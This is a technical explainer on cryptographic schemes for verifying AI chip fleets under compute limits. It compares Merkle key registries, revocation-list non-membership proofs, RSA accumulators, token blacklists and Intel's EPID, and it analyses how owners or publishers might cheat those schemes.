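In 2023, Celi, Levin and Rowell showed in *CDLS* that forging a proof is easier than this. The coin tosses come from a hash of the cheat's commitments, so the cheat can keep changing one commitment until most of the tosses are favourable. Getting at least 90 favourable tosses out of 128 takes about 400,000 tries, which a computer can do easily. The forgery then passes roughly once in 2,300 submissions.

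Checking all 128 rounds would take about three seconds, but would not fix every flaw. Celi and colleagues also found that a prover could learn the challenge for the point-addition step before committing to its opening message, which lets it forge that step. *ZKAttest* had repaired a 2018 protocol whose verifier ignored one of the commitments. Special-purpose proofs can be fast, but each one needs its own security analysis, and two versions of this one were flawed. The repaired version in *CDLS* is about ten times as fast as Cloudflare's code.

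When Cloudflare announced its system, it was a demonstration and was not in production. The demonstration added the visitor's real key to a list of randomly generated ones, so it tested the computation but gave no real privacy. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of @cloudflare/zkp-ecdsa* lists the latest release as more than three years old, but Ecosyste.ms also records a code change in August 2025.

*Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding* (Celi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reuses the signature half of the proof. It proposes an internet standard, designed with the European Union's identity wallet in mind, for proving that a digital credential belongs to the phone presenting it. The design has no list of keys, because the credential's issuer vouches for the phone's key.

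A fleet proof could not use *ZKAttest* unchanged, because the verifier needs the hash of the signed message, and in a usage report that message contains the secret counter. The chip could instead sign a Pedersen commitment to its counter and give the owner the random number used to make the commitment. The verifier could then add up 20,000 public commitments, and the owner would prove that the counters' total is below the limit.

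### Keys shared by 100,000 devices

The entries on Cloudflare's list were attestation keys, each shared by many tokens. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, requires at least 100,000 devices per key so that a signature cannot identify one person's token. According to Cloudflare, some manufacturers have not met this requirement, perhaps because they don't sell enough devices.

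When a batch of tokens shares one key and someone extracts it from a single token, removing the key from the list rejects every token in the batch. This is a nuisance for a website, whose visitors can solve a puzzle instead. But a batch of 100,000 H100s is about as many as a frontier training cluster contains, and if their shared key were removed, the cluster's owner could no longer prove anything about those chips.

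A shared key also makes it impossible to count chips. Two reports signed with the same key could come from two chips or from one chip twice, and a uniqueness tag based on the key would not distinguish the two cases. AI chips avoid both problems because each has its own identity key, but a list of individual keys is far longer than Cloudflare's.

### A registry of individual chip keys

The Groth–Kohlweiss method works with lists whose length is a power of two, so it would pad a list of ten million chips to 2²⁴ entries, or 16.8 million. Based on the operation counts in the Groth–Kohlweiss paper, the prover would need about 805 million multiplications for each chip and the verifier about 34 million. For a fleet of 20,000 chips, the verifier would need about 670 billion.

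A Merkle tree is more practical. The publisher puts each accepted chip's key in its own leaf and publishes the root, which becomes a public input to the proof. A tree with 23 levels holds about 8.4 million leaves, so ten million chips need 24 levels. For each chip, the owner supplies a private path of 24 hashes, or 768 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

The work this saves depends on which key is in the leaf. A GPU's identity key is permanent, but its attestation key probably changes when its firmware does. The leaf should also include the hash that commits to the secret used to compute the chip's uniqueness tag.

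| For each chip | Certificates and status answers | Registry of identity keys | Registry of attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hashes in the path | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| New entry needed | never | never | after each firmware update |
| Signature checks for 20,000 chips | about 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The identity-key version still has to check the attestation certificate and the usage report. It is probably the better choice, because otherwise every firmware update would require millions of new entries. The hashes add little computation. Even at six times the 40,000 zkVM cycles that Bak estimated for a Merkle proof, a 24-hash path would take under 2 per cent of the cycles needed to check one P-384 signature.

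To revoke a chip, the publisher replaces its leaf with an empty value and publishes a new root. The chip's old path does not lead to the new root, so its key fails the check. This means chips don't need a separate proof that their keys are absent from a list of bad keys. The circuit must reject the empty value as a key, and the verifier must accept only proofs that use the current root.

Every deletion changes exactly one hash in the path of each remaining chip. The owner should update its paths from a full copy of the tree, which has about 320 megabytes of leaf hashes. Asking the publisher for individual paths would reveal which chips it owns, as querying Nvidia's status service does.

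Deleting a key from the list can also hide a chip's work. An owner could run a chip heavily for two months, report it destroyed, and have its key deleted before the quarter ends, which would remove the chip's count from the total. The key of a chip retired in the ordinary way should therefore stay on the list until the quarter's proof is complete. A stolen key must be deleted at once, and the owner would then have to account for that chip openly.

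### False entries and missing chips

A registry limits the damage from a stolen issuer key. The thief can still certify chips that don't exist, but those certificates are useless unless the publisher adds the fake chips' keys to the tree. Anyone with a copy of the tree can count its entries.

The count also helps detect chips that an owner leaves out of its proof. If every owner gave a proof against the same root, the declared fleet sizes should add up to the number of chips in the registry. Any shortfall would show how many chips were missing, but not who had them. If only some owners took part, the shortfall would be only an upper limit on the number missing.

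However, the registry's publisher can now pass off fake keys as genuine, which the thief no longer can. It could add 20,000 keys generated on a laptop, and a friendly company could use them to sign zero counts and submit those in place of its busy chips' reports. The fake keys would make up 0.2 per cent of a registry of ten million, and outside estimates of chip production are unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal so small an excess.

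The publisher could also remove the keys of a rival's working chips from the list. This is easier to detect, because anyone can compare the new tree with the old one. The owner could produce the chip's certificate and ask for its key to be restored, but this would reveal that it owns the chip.

The publisher could also delete chips from the list to learn who owns them. Suppose it suspects that 500 particular chips belong to a certain company. It deletes them and waits for the next proof. If the declared fleet shrinks by 500, the guess was probably right. Cloudflare saw a related danger in its own system and wanted a safeguard against lists designed to pinpoint particular keys. For instance, a website could give a visitor a list with one real key and thousands of fake ones. Using one public root for all owners prevents this kind of targeted list, and requiring a published reason for every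 deletion would make it harder to spy by deleting chips.

### Several witnesses at the factory

No single publisher would satisfy two rival states. Petrie and Aarne briefly suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table instead, but they don't say what should happen when the tables disagree.

Witnesses can easily compare their tables if each builds a Merkle tree in which a chip's serial number determines its position. Identical tables then have identical roots. If the roots differ, anyone can follow the differing hashes down the tree and find a disputed entry in 24 steps.

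The parties would have to agree in advance on how many tables must contain a key before it counts as genuine. That number determines how many dishonest witnesses it takes to cheat.

| Witnesses | Tables that must list the key | Needed to add a false chip | Needed to strike out a real chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

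Two rivals with no neutral third party should probably require each key to be in both tables. Each could then exclude the other's chips, but the victim would notice immediately and could retaliate, while a false chip might stay hidden for years. They wouldn't need a joint registry, because the proof could take both roots as public inputs and show that each key is in both trees. This needs 48 hashes per chip instead of 24.

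If a table's witness copies the public keys from the factory's computer, the factory can include keys that don't belong to any chip. The witness should instead send each finished chip a random challenge and check the signed answer. Even this would not reveal whether someone kept a copy of the chip's private key during manufacturing.

Witnesses also cannot observe the manufacture of chips that are already in use. Nvidia keeps each H100's public identity key, so it could publish a table of these keys without handling the chips, but a rival state would have to trust Nvidia that the table was accurate. The alternative is for inspectors to visit data centres and challenge each chip, which would show them exactly where the chips are.

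## Proving that a certificate is not on a revocation list

If there is no registry of accepted keys, the owner has to prove that each chip's serial number is absent from the revocation list whose digest is *D*. zk-X509 can do this by reading the whole signed list inside every proof. A sorted tree, a sparse tree, an RSA accumulator and a list of one-time tokens all need less work.

Most of the research is about digital credentials, such as a driving licence on a phone. The holder of a credential also wants to prove that it is valid without revealing which one it is. In *zkRevoke*, Manimaran, Raikwar and colleagues (2026) tested a system with a million credentials, of which the issuer revoked 10,000 over a year. They took the 1 per cent rate from studies of website certificates. The rate for AI chips is probably much lower, but 10,000 entries is a useful size for comparing the constructions.

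### Two neighbours in a sorted tree

Suppose the manufacturer has revoked serial numbers 12, 31 and 58, and an owner wants to prove that chip 40 is not among them. The manufacturer sorts the revoked numbers and puts each in a leaf of a Merkle tree. *Non-membership tree*, a design note on private credentials, adds a leaf with the lowest possible number at the start and one with the highest at the end, so every serial number has a neighbour on both sides. The manufacturer then signs the root.

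The owner gives the circuit the leaves 31 and 58 with their paths to the root. The circuit checks that

1. both leaves are in the tree;
2. they are next to each other;
3. 31 < 40 < 58.

The list is sorted, so 40 cannot be on it if two adjacent leaves are on either side of 40. Without the second check, that the leaves are adjacent, the owner of revoked chip 31 could make it pass as unrevoked by supplying 12 and 58, which are genuine leaves on either side of 31.

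The proof must also hide which two neighbouring list entries the chip's certificate falls between. If a list of 10,000 entries covers a million chips, about 100 chips fall between each pair of neighbours, so revealing the pair would almost identify the chip.

X.509 serial numbers are unique only within one issuer, so two factories can both issue a certificate numbered 31. Each leaf should therefore contain a hash of the issuer's key and the serial number together, and the leaves should be sorted by hash. With 10,000 entries the tree has 14 levels, and checking the two paths takes 28 hashes.

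Adding an entry is awkward. If the manufacturer revokes chip 20, then 31 and 58 each move along by one place, and nearly every hash in the tree may change. An indexed Merkle tree avoids this by storing the next revoked number in each leaf:

(0, 12), (12, 31), (31, 58), (58, maximum).

The single leaf (31, 58) now proves that 40 is absent, so the proof needs 14 path hashes instead of 28. To revoke chip 45, the manufacturer changes (31, 58) to (31, 45) and adds (45, 58) in the next free position, since the leaves no longer have to be in order.

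Aztec's *Indexed Merkle Tree (Nullifier Tree)* describes this structure for a private blockchain, which uses it to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Such trees can be far larger than any likely list of revoked chips. *imt-tree*, a software library for voting with the cryptocurrency Zcash, covers about 51 million entries with a tree of 29 levels.

An indexed tree is reliable only if its builder links the leaves correctly. If the builder added (31, 58) but left an old leaf (12, 58) unchanged, the owner of chip 31 could use the old leaf to prove that the chip was never revoked. Anyone with the full list can detect this by rebuilding the tree and comparing roots.

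### An empty position in a sparse tree

A sparse Merkle tree has a position for every possible serial number, and the manufacturer marks the positions of revoked chips. To prove that chip 40 is not revoked, the owner shows that position 40 is empty.

With serial numbers from 0 to 63, the tree has six levels. The owner starts with the empty value at position 40 and supplies the neighbouring hash at each level.

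| Level | Neighbouring positions | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | empty |
| 2 | 42–43 | empty |
| 3 | 44–47 | empty |
| 4 | 32–39 | empty |
| 5 | 48–63 | 58 |
| 6 | 0–31 | 12 and 31 |

The circuit computes the hashes up the tree and compares the result with the published root. The binary digits of 40, 101000, determine whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right, so the owner can't substitute the path of a different position that is empty.

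The tree takes little storage because all empty regions of the same size have the same hash, so anyone can compute those hashes in advance and store only the others. However, the proof is longer because it needs one hash for every bit of the serial number. Petkus's *Efficient (Non-)Membership Tree from Multicollision-Resistance with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Proofs* puts the depth at up to 256 levels for full security, and Aztec counts 254 hashes per proof.

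A common shortcut is to move each entry up to the highest point in the tree with no other entries below it. In the example, 58 is the only revoked number that is 32 or higher, so it moves to just below the root. The path for chip 40 then reaches 58 after one step, and the circuit only has to check that 58 is not 40. With 10,000 random entries, 32 levels are almost always enough.

*Merkle Tree-Based Revocation Mechanisms for Verifiable Credentials* tested sparse trees of up to 32 levels on an Apple M2 Pro laptop. Proofs took 250 to 350 milliseconds to generate and about 9 to verify. At 32 levels, the circuit had about 1,710 (22 per cent) more constraints than one for an ordinary membership proof. That implies roughly 9,500 constraints for the sparse tree and 7,800, or about 240 per hash, for the ordinary one.

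Using a tree with fewer levels does not always make proving faster. Verkle trees give each node many children and replace the hashes with commitments, which makes the paths much shorter. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of tree on a desktop computer. Proofs took a median of 0.37 seconds with a sparse Merkle tree and 2.11 seconds with a Verkle tree, because checking the commitments inside the circuit took more time than the shorter paths saved.

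### LeanIMT+

The same laptop benchmarks covered LeanIMT, a Merkle tree that grows only as entries arrive, so 10,000 entries take 14 levels. It can prove that a key is in a list but not that it is absent. The table gives browser measurements for trees with 1,024 entries, plus rebuilding times from Plasencia and Watanabe's *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials*.

| Operation | LeanIMT (presence) | Sparse tree (absence) |
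|---|---|---|
| Add one entry | 0.12 ms | 2.67 ms |
| Generate a zero-knowledge proof | 300 ms | 456 ms |
| Rebuild a tree of 2,048 entries | 0.27 s | 4.6 s |
| Rebuild a tree of 10,000 entries | 1.2 s | about 25 s (estimate) |

The benchmark report listed a faster structure for absence proofs as its next step. Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE), a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, published one on 24 June 2026 in *LeanIMT+* (Plasencia, 2026). A companion post, *Privacy-Preserving Revocation for Verifiable Credentials Using Zero-Knowledge Non-Membership Proofs* (Plasencia, 2026), applies zero-knowledge absence proofs to private revocation.

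LeanIMT+ is an indexed tree that can prove either that an entry is in the tree or that it is not, according to DepScope's *@zk-kit/lean-imt-plus.circom* (2026), a listing of the circuit code. PSE released the code as version 0.1.0 on 20 July, four days after it released the library for building the trees.

Its circuit size can be estimated from the older benchmarks. For a list of 10,000 entries, a proof of absence takes 14 hashes for the path and one for the leaf, at about 240 constraints each. Comparing the serial number with its neighbours adds perhaps 1,300 constraints, because the circuit has to split the numbers into bits. The total is about 5,000, roughly half as many as for the sparse tree at 32 levels. Proving time would fall by less than half, because part of it is fixed overhead.

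#### The choice of hash function

The choice of hash function can matter more than the shape of the tree. These benchmarks use Poseidon, a hash designed for circuits. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a SHA-type hash can need tens of thousands of constraints where Poseidon needs hundreds. With a SHA-type hash, a 14-level path could therefore take as much work as a signature check.

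The speed of proving standard hashes may soon stop being a problem. In August 2026, an Ethereum Foundation researcher announced that the foundation was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer because new proof systems handle standard hashes quickly. One of them, Flock, proves 30,700 Keccak hashes per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max. At that speed, 1,000 paths of 14 hashes would take about half a second. Flock is a prototype, and its developers advise against using it in production. For a treaty digest that must stay secure for years, a standard hash seems worth some extra computation, since Poseidon has had much less scrutiny.

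### An RSA accumulator

An accumulator condenses the list into one number whose size never changes. In an RSA accumulator, each certificate has its own prime number. The publisher chooses a base *g* and a modulus *N*, which is the product of two large secret primes. If the revoked certificates have the primes 3 and 5, the published value is

*A* = *g*³ˣ⁵ = *g*¹⁵ modulo *N*.

Suppose a chip's prime is 7. Because 7 does not divide 15, some multiple of 15 is exactly one more than a multiple of 7. In this case 15 − 2·7 = 1, so

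*g*¹⁵ = (*g*²)⁷ · *g*.

The owner supplies *B* = *g*² as the witness, and the circuit checks that *B*⁷ · *g* = *A*. For a chip with prime *x*, the witness usually also needs a multiplier *a*, and the check becomes *Aᵃ* = *Bˣ* · *g*.

The owner of a revoked chip can't pass this check. For the revoked prime 5, the owner would need *a* and *B* such that *g*¹⁵ᵃ = *B*⁵ · *g*. Dividing both sides by *B*⁵ gives

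(*g*³ᵃ / *B*)⁵ = *g*.

The owner would therefore have found a fifth root of *g*. The strong RSA assumption is that nobody can feasibly find *any* root of a random *g* modulo *N* without knowing the two secret primes.

#### Why the set-up matters

Anyone who knows the secret primes can calculate roots and forge witnesses. If *N* = 13 × 17 = 221 and *g* = 2, the accumulator is 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which is 60 modulo 221. The honest chip's witness is 4, and 4⁷ · 2 is also 60 modulo 221.

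Someone who knows the factors 13 and 17 can find that 32 is a fifth root of 2 modulo 221, since 32⁵ leaves 2. They calculate 2³ / 32, which is 166, and offer it as the witness for the revoked prime 5. The revoked key passes the check because 166⁵ · 2 again leaves 60.

A real *N* has at least 2,048 bits, so it is much harder to factor than 221. But whoever generates *N* knows its factors at the time. If a manufacturer generated *N* alone, it could use them to give a friendly company false witnesses for stolen keys, and the resulting proofs would look valid. Rival states would therefore have to generate *N* jointly without either learning the factors.

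The owner must not be able to choose its chip's prime, because it would pick one that is not on the list. The owner could derive the prime from a hash of the serial number, but the circuit must then check that the derivation is correct, including that the result is prime. Having the manufacturer put the prime in the certificate would be simpler, but existing GPU certificates have no field for it.

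#### Large numbers and changing witnesses

With 256-bit primes, raising a 2,048-bit number to a power of that size takes about 380 multiplications. The full check needs two of these powers, for a total of about 770 multiplications, compared with 17 for an ordinary RSA signature. Each multiplication also produces a quotient and a remainder of about 2,048 bits each, which the circuit must check bit by bit. The check therefore needs at least 3 million constraints, hundreds of times as many as a tree needs.

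Special-purpose proofs that don't use a circuit are much faster. Plasencia and Watanabe give indicative times of 11.5 milliseconds to generate a proof of absence and 14.3 milliseconds to verify it. A fleet proof would still have to link each of these proofs to the hidden certificate that contains the chip's prime.

Every revocation also changes every witness. If the manufacturer revokes a certificate with the prime 11, the accumulator becomes *g*¹⁶⁵. The chip with prime 7 now needs *a* = 2 and *B* = *g*⁴⁷, because 2 × 165 = 47 × 7 + 1. These updates can take up most of the holder's computing time. Manimaran and colleagues measured IRMA, an identity app with an accumulator of valid credentials, and found that a day's check took the holder 8 milliseconds, about 70 per cent of which was spent updating the witness.

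Pairing-based accumulators use points on special elliptic curves instead of large moduli. Plasencia and Watanabe compared two designs. Vitto and Biryukov's 2020 design has 144-byte witnesses and processed a batch of 10,000 changes in 2.24 milliseconds. Karantaidou and Baldimtsi's design took 297 milliseconds. In pairing-based designs the publisher usually holds a secret number, which raises the same trust problem as the factors of *N*. According to the *Non-membership tree* note, RSA accumulators are harder to check in the proof system it uses, and pairing-based ones do not fit that system.

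### A blacklist of one-time tokens

In *zkRevoke*, the verifier searches the list itself, so the circuit needs no proof of absence. The issuer puts a secret seed into each credential and divides time into periods, for example days. A credential's token for one day is

token = *H*(seed, day),

where *H* is a hash function. Each day, the issuer publishes that day's tokens for all revoked credentials. The holder gives the verifier its own token, and the verifier checks that it is not on the list.

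The holder must also prove that the token is correct. The circuit checks that the issuer signed the seed, that the token is the hash of the seed and the day, and that the proof answers the verifier's random challenge. The last check stops a verifier from presenting the proof elsewhere as its own.

Manimaran and colleagues measured this on a desktop computer with a 12-core Apple M4 Pro. The circuit has 9,315 constraints, including 7,993 for the signature and 661 for the token. A proof is 164 bytes long and takes 30 milliseconds to generate and 0.7 milliseconds to verify. The signature needs so few constraints because, unlike Nvidia's, it uses a curve chosen to suit the circuit.

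#### How long a verifier can track a credential

The researchers wanted to stop verifiers from monitoring people indefinitely. For example, a prospective employer should be able to check an applicant's digital employee card during hiring, but should not learn a year later that the applicant has left the old job.

The holder therefore chooses how many tokens to give the verifier. With 26 daily tokens, the verifier can check the credential's status for 26 days without contacting the holder again, but it can't calculate the token for day 27 without the seed. The 26 proofs total about 4 kilobytes, compared with 85 to 415 kilobytes of proofs and witness updates in IRMA over the same period.

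The published verification algorithm seems to contain a mistake. It rejects a credential only if the day is outside the agreed period and the credential has also expired, when either condition should be enough. An implementation that copied it would accept an expired credential for as long as the holder had supplied tokens.

#### Reusing the uniqueness tag

A fleet proof could use this method with almost no extra computation. The uniqueness tag is already a function of a chip's secret and the period, so it could also serve as the token. The manufacturer would publish the tags of revoked chips for the quarter, and the verifier would look for matches. If a theft were discovered months later, the manufacturer could publish the stolen chip's tags for past quarters, and the verifier could identify which old proofs included it. With the trees and accumulators, the owner would have to make a new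 proof.

The serious drawback is that the manufacturer must know every chip's secret to publish these tags, so it can also compute the tags of unrevoked chips. With the manufacturer's help, anyone who has a fleet proof can learn exactly which chips are in the fleet. Manimaran and colleagues assume that issuers do not leak information about holders to verifiers. That is reasonable for an employer issuing staff cards, but not for a chip manufacturer under the jurisdiction of the state that checks the proof.

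### The four constructions for 1,000 chips

The table compares the constructions for 10,000 revoked certificates and a fleet of 1,000 chips. It covers only the revocation check on each chip's own certificate and shows the sorted tree in its plain and indexed forms.

| Construction | Published data | Private witness per chip | Constraints for 1,000 chips | To revoke one more certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
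| Sorted tree, two neighbours | 32 bytes | 960 bytes | 8 million | rebuild up to 10,000 leaves |
| Indexed tree, such as LeanIMT+ | 32 bytes | 510 bytes | 5 million | change one leaf and add one |
| Sparse tree, 32 levels | 32 bytes | 1,020 bytes | 9.5 million | change one leaf and its path |
| RSA accumulator | 256 bytes | 290 bytes | at least 3 billion | raise *A* to one more power |
| Token blacklist | 320 kilobytes | 32 bytes | 0.7 million | add one token in every period |

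The constraint counts are estimates. The tree counts assume Poseidon at about 240 constraints per hash, and the RSA count assumes 256-bit primes. The token count is scaled up from the measured 661 constraints, and is zero if the proof already contains a uniqueness tag. The published data for the trees is only the root, but someone also has to distribute the list owners need to compute their witnesses.

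All the methods except the RSA accumulator add very little to a fleet proof. NOPE's circuit has about 1.1 million constraints for three signatures. At that rate, three signatures for each of 1,000 chips would take over a billion constraints, so even the sparse tree would add less than 1 per cent. An indexed tree is probably the best choice when the manufacturer can't be trusted with the chips' secrets. The RSA accumulator would make the proof several times as large and need a much riskier set-up, in exchange for a somewhat smaller witness.

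#### Updating witnesses without revealing the chips

Updating witnesses is a heavier burden for phones than for data centres. A phone user may want to delegate the work to a server, and *Private Delegation of (Non-)Membership Proof Updates in Cryptographic Accumulators* (Soóki-Tóth, Glasz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this privately. The owner of a fleet of chips can download the whole list, which takes 320 kilobytes at 32 bytes per entry, and compute all the witnesses locally. As with a key registry, no request then identifies a particular chip.

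If each factory key has its own revocation list, the lists an owner downloads can show which factories its chips came from, even if it downloads each list in full. The *Non-membership tree* note suggests fetching other lists to hide this. A manufacturer could also combine all the lists into one tree.

### Checking a whole fleet at once

If the owner covers all its chips in one proof, the tree paths overlap near the root, and the hashes they share need to be computed only once. In an indexed tree of 10,000 entries, checking 1,000 chips separately takes 14,000 path hashes. Checking them together should take about 3,500, assuming the chips are spread evenly over the leaves.

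RSA accumulators can combine many checks into one equation. *Set accumulators*, a lecture from the University of Pisa, calls this a batch non-membership proof. With 3 and 5 revoked and two chips with the primes 7 and 11, the owner multiplies the chips' primes to get 77. Since 36 × 15 = 7 × 77 + 1,

(*g*¹⁵)³⁶ = (*g*⁷)⁷⁷ · *g*.

One witness, *g*⁷, now covers both chips. This saves data but very little work in a circuit, because the product of 1,000 primes has about as many digits as the primes have in total, and the multiplier is about as long as the product.

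For a large fleet, it may be better to have no tree at all. The owner can put the entire revocation list into the circuit once and merge it with the fleet's serial numbers. Suppose the fleet has chips 25, 40 and 70. The merged list is

12, 25, 31, 40, 58, 70.

The circuit checks that each number is larger than the one before. If the fleet included revoked chip 31, that number would appear twice and the check would fail. The check would also fail if the owner entered chip 40 twice, so it catches double counting within the proof. Uniqueness tags would still be needed to catch a chip that appears in two owners' proofs.

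The circuit must also confirm that the merged list contains exactly the entries of the other two. It can pick a random number *X* after the prover has committed to all three lists and compare two products:

∏(*X* − merged entries) = ∏(*X* − revoked entries) · ∏(*X* − fleet entries).

If the lists differ, the products almost certainly differ too. This takes about one multiplication per entry.

Hashing the full 320-kilobyte list takes about 2,400 runs of Keccak, however many chips the owner has. Checking a separate tree path for each of 20,000 chips would take 280,000 hashes. Trees are better when the owner makes a separate proof for each chip, because each proof would otherwise have to read the full list. Alternatively, each chip's proof could output a commitment to its serial number, and the final proof, which adds up the counters, could do the merging.

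### Missing entries and conflicting digests

All these constructions prove that a certificate is absent from a particular list. If the issuer leaves a stolen key off the list, the thief's proof is as valid as an honest owner's. The issuer may not know about the theft or may prefer not to publish it.

Issuers have a commercial reason to publish less revocation data. Hoops, Gebele and Matthes (2025) point out in *CRSet* that this data can expose an issuer's internal business. For example, revoked employee cards can reveal staff turnover. A chip manufacturer's list would show how many keys had leaked or how many devices had failed. Hoops and colleagues treat this exposure as a privacy problem to fix, but the exposed information is useful evidence when enforcing a limit on computing, because outsiders have more difficulty checking a list for omissions when its entries are hidden.

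The parties could agree on a rule for adding keys to the revocation list that does not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. For example, someone could show that a chip's key had leaked by using it to sign a fresh challenge outside the chip. The manufacturer would then have to list the key by a fixed deadline. If the list were public, the person who reported the key could check that it had been added. This rule would not help if only the thief knew that a key had been stolen.

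Token blacklists are harder to audit because the issuer replaces every token each period, and nobody without the seeds can link the new tokens to the old ones. An issuer could replace the token for a friendly company's stolen key with a random number without changing the list's length. Manimaran and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the issuer follows the protocol.

An issuer can also sign two different lists. It could give most verifiers a digest of a list that includes the stolen key, and give one verifier a digest of a list that omits it. A company friendly with the issuer can then prove to that verifier that the key is not on the second list, and the signature and date will both be correct. The verifier can discover the problem only by comparing its digest with someone else's.

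Website certificates have a partial remedy in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A log's operator can prove that its newest digest covers everything in an earlier one, so the operator can't delete an entry without detection. *Efficient Merkle-Tree Consistent Accumulator* (Mendonca, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient way to produce such proofs. A revocation log of this kind would have to keep expired certificates, which issuers normally remove from their lists. Verifiers would also need to compare digests, because an issuer could maintain two separate logs, each consistent over time.

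In an indexed tree, adding an entry changes an existing leaf, so the publisher needs a different proof that it has only added entries. Proving 1,024 additions to a tree of 32 levels takes about 131,000 hashes if they are proved one at a time, or 66,600 if they are proved as a batch, according to the formulas in *Interval Merkle Tree*, a design note on a similar tree for use in circuits. For a list of only 10,000 entries, it is easier to give everyone the full list to compare with the previous one.

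If a limit has only two parties, both can download the list on the agreed date, rebuild the tree and sign the same digest *D* before the owner starts the proof. Neither could then claim to have received a different list.

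## Intel's anonymous attestation scheme and its revocation lists

In the designs above, each chip signs with a key that identifies it, and the owner then hides that key inside a proof. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) scheme instead makes the signature itself anonymous. A verifier can tell that a genuine, unrevoked Intel chip signed a message, but not which chip.

Intel put EPID into its chipsets from 2008 and its processors from 2011. By September 2016 it had issued more than 2.5 billion credentials, according to its white paper *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*. It used them for copy protection and firmware updates, and later for SGX attestation.

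### From Direct Anonymous Attestation to EPID

EPID grew out of Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), a scheme for the small security chip in PCs called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In an early plan for TPMs, a certification authority would check a TPM's permanent key and issue it a certificate under a pseudonym. If the authority shared its records with a verifier, the two could identify the TPM, much as someone could use Nvidia's status logs to identify the chips in a fleet. In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published DAA, which needs no such intermediary. The industry group that sets TPM standards adopted DAA in version 1.2 of its specification.

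DAA is a kind of group signature, in which many private keys share one public key. Nobody can identify the signer in DAA, unlike in most group signature schemes, where a manager can. This protects privacy but makes revocation harder. If a thief extracted a TPM's key and kept it secret, nobody could revoke it for all verifiers. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2007) added ways to revoke such a key without letting anyone identify signers.

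The 2007 scheme used RSA-sized numbers. Three years later, Brickell and Li rebuilt it on elliptic curves in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, which cut the private key from 670 bytes to 129 and the signature from 2,800 bytes to 257. Anonymity is easy to get wrong in such schemes. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found and fixed a privacy flaw in the original DAA that an attacker could exploit just by watching.

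### How a chip signs

The chip first joins a group. It picks a secret number *f* and sends the issuer a commitment that hides *f*. The issuer then returns a credential on *f* without ever seeing it. In the elliptic-curve version, the credential is a set of values *A*, *x* and *y* such that

*A*ˣ⁺ᵞ = *g*₁ · *h*₁ᶠ · *h*₂ʸ,

where *γ* is the issuer's secret key and *g*₁, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are public. Finding a valid *A* for a new *f* is infeasible without *γ*. A verifier can still check the equation, using the issuer's public key and an operation on curve points called a pairing.

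To sign a message, the chip picks a base *B* and computes

*K* = *Bᶠ*.

The chip puts *B* and *K* in the signature, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it has a credential on the same *f*. The chip never reveals *A*, because a repeated *A* would link its signatures. Instead, it multiplies *A* by a fresh random factor each time and proves that the result comes from a valid credential.

In arithmetic modulo 23, for example, a chip with the secret *f* = 5 and the base *B* = 2 computes 2⁵ = 32, so *K* is 9. If it picks the base 3 for its next signature, it computes 3⁵ = 243, so *K* is 13. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can calculate *f* from *B* and *K*, or tell that two such pairs share the same *f*.

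All this assumes that the chip picks *f* itself. A manufacturer that generated *f* and loaded it at the factory could recognise every signature the chip ever made.

### Revoking a secret that has leaked

Suppose someone posts the secret 5 on the internet. The issuer checks that it belongs to a valid credential and adds it to the private-key revocation list. A verifier who receives the pair (2, 9) raises 2 to the power of each secret on the list. The secret 5 gives 9, which matches the pair, so the verifier rejects the signature.

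The chip does no extra work, and the verifier does one exponentiation for each secret on the list. Brickell and Li deliberately made the check work on old signatures too, so a verifier can find every past report made with the leaked key. Unrevoked chips stay anonymous because nobody else knows their secrets.

However, this method works only once the secret is known. Brickell and Li give the example of a server that sends decryption keys for films to genuine devices. A thief with a stolen EPID key could obtain a film key and build it into copying software without publishing the EPID key. Investigators could extract the film key from the software and trace it to the EPID signature the thief used to get it, but they still would not have the secret that produced the signature.

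### Revoking the maker of a signature

The issuer can put the pair (*B*ᵢ, *K*ᵢ) from such a signature on a signature revocation list. Every chip in the group must then prove that its secret did not produce any pair on the list.

Suppose the list contains the pair (3, 6), made with a stolen secret that nobody but the thief knows. An honest chip with the secret 5 has to show that 3⁵ is not 6. It could simply reveal 3⁵, which is 13, but it would then reveal the same 13 in every signature. It instead picks a random number, say 4, and computes three values modulo 23:

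*U* = 3⁴ = 12, *V* = 6⁴ = 8 and *W* = *U*⁵ = 18.

The chip proves in zero knowledge that it used the same random number for *U* and *V*, and that the exponent in *W* is its certified secret. The verifier then checks that *V* and *W* differ. The stolen secret in this example is 8, so if the thief tries the same proof, *W* = 12⁸ = 8. This equals *V*, so the verifier rejects the proof.

The chip must give a separate proof for each entry on the list. In the elliptic-curve version, each proof takes three exponentiations for the chip and two for the verifier, or two for the chip and one for the verifier if they batch the proofs. Without batching, the 10,000 entries used to compare revocation lists in the previous section would require 30,000 exponentiations from each chip, and a verifier checking a fleet of 20,000 chips would do 400 million. A Merkle tree avoids this growth because doubling the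 list adds only one or two hashes to each proof.

Brickell and Li considered the overhead acceptable because they expected revocations to be rare. They argued that extracting a key from hardware would take a physical attack, and that a stolen or resold computer would not need to be revoked because it is still genuine. Intel nevertheless tried to keep the list short. According to Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, the issuer adds a suspect signature to the signature list only after checking that it did not come from a secret already revoked. If a secret leaks later, the issuer removes the entries that came from it. Until then, one stolen key can account for several entries, because nobody can tell that the signatures came from the same key.

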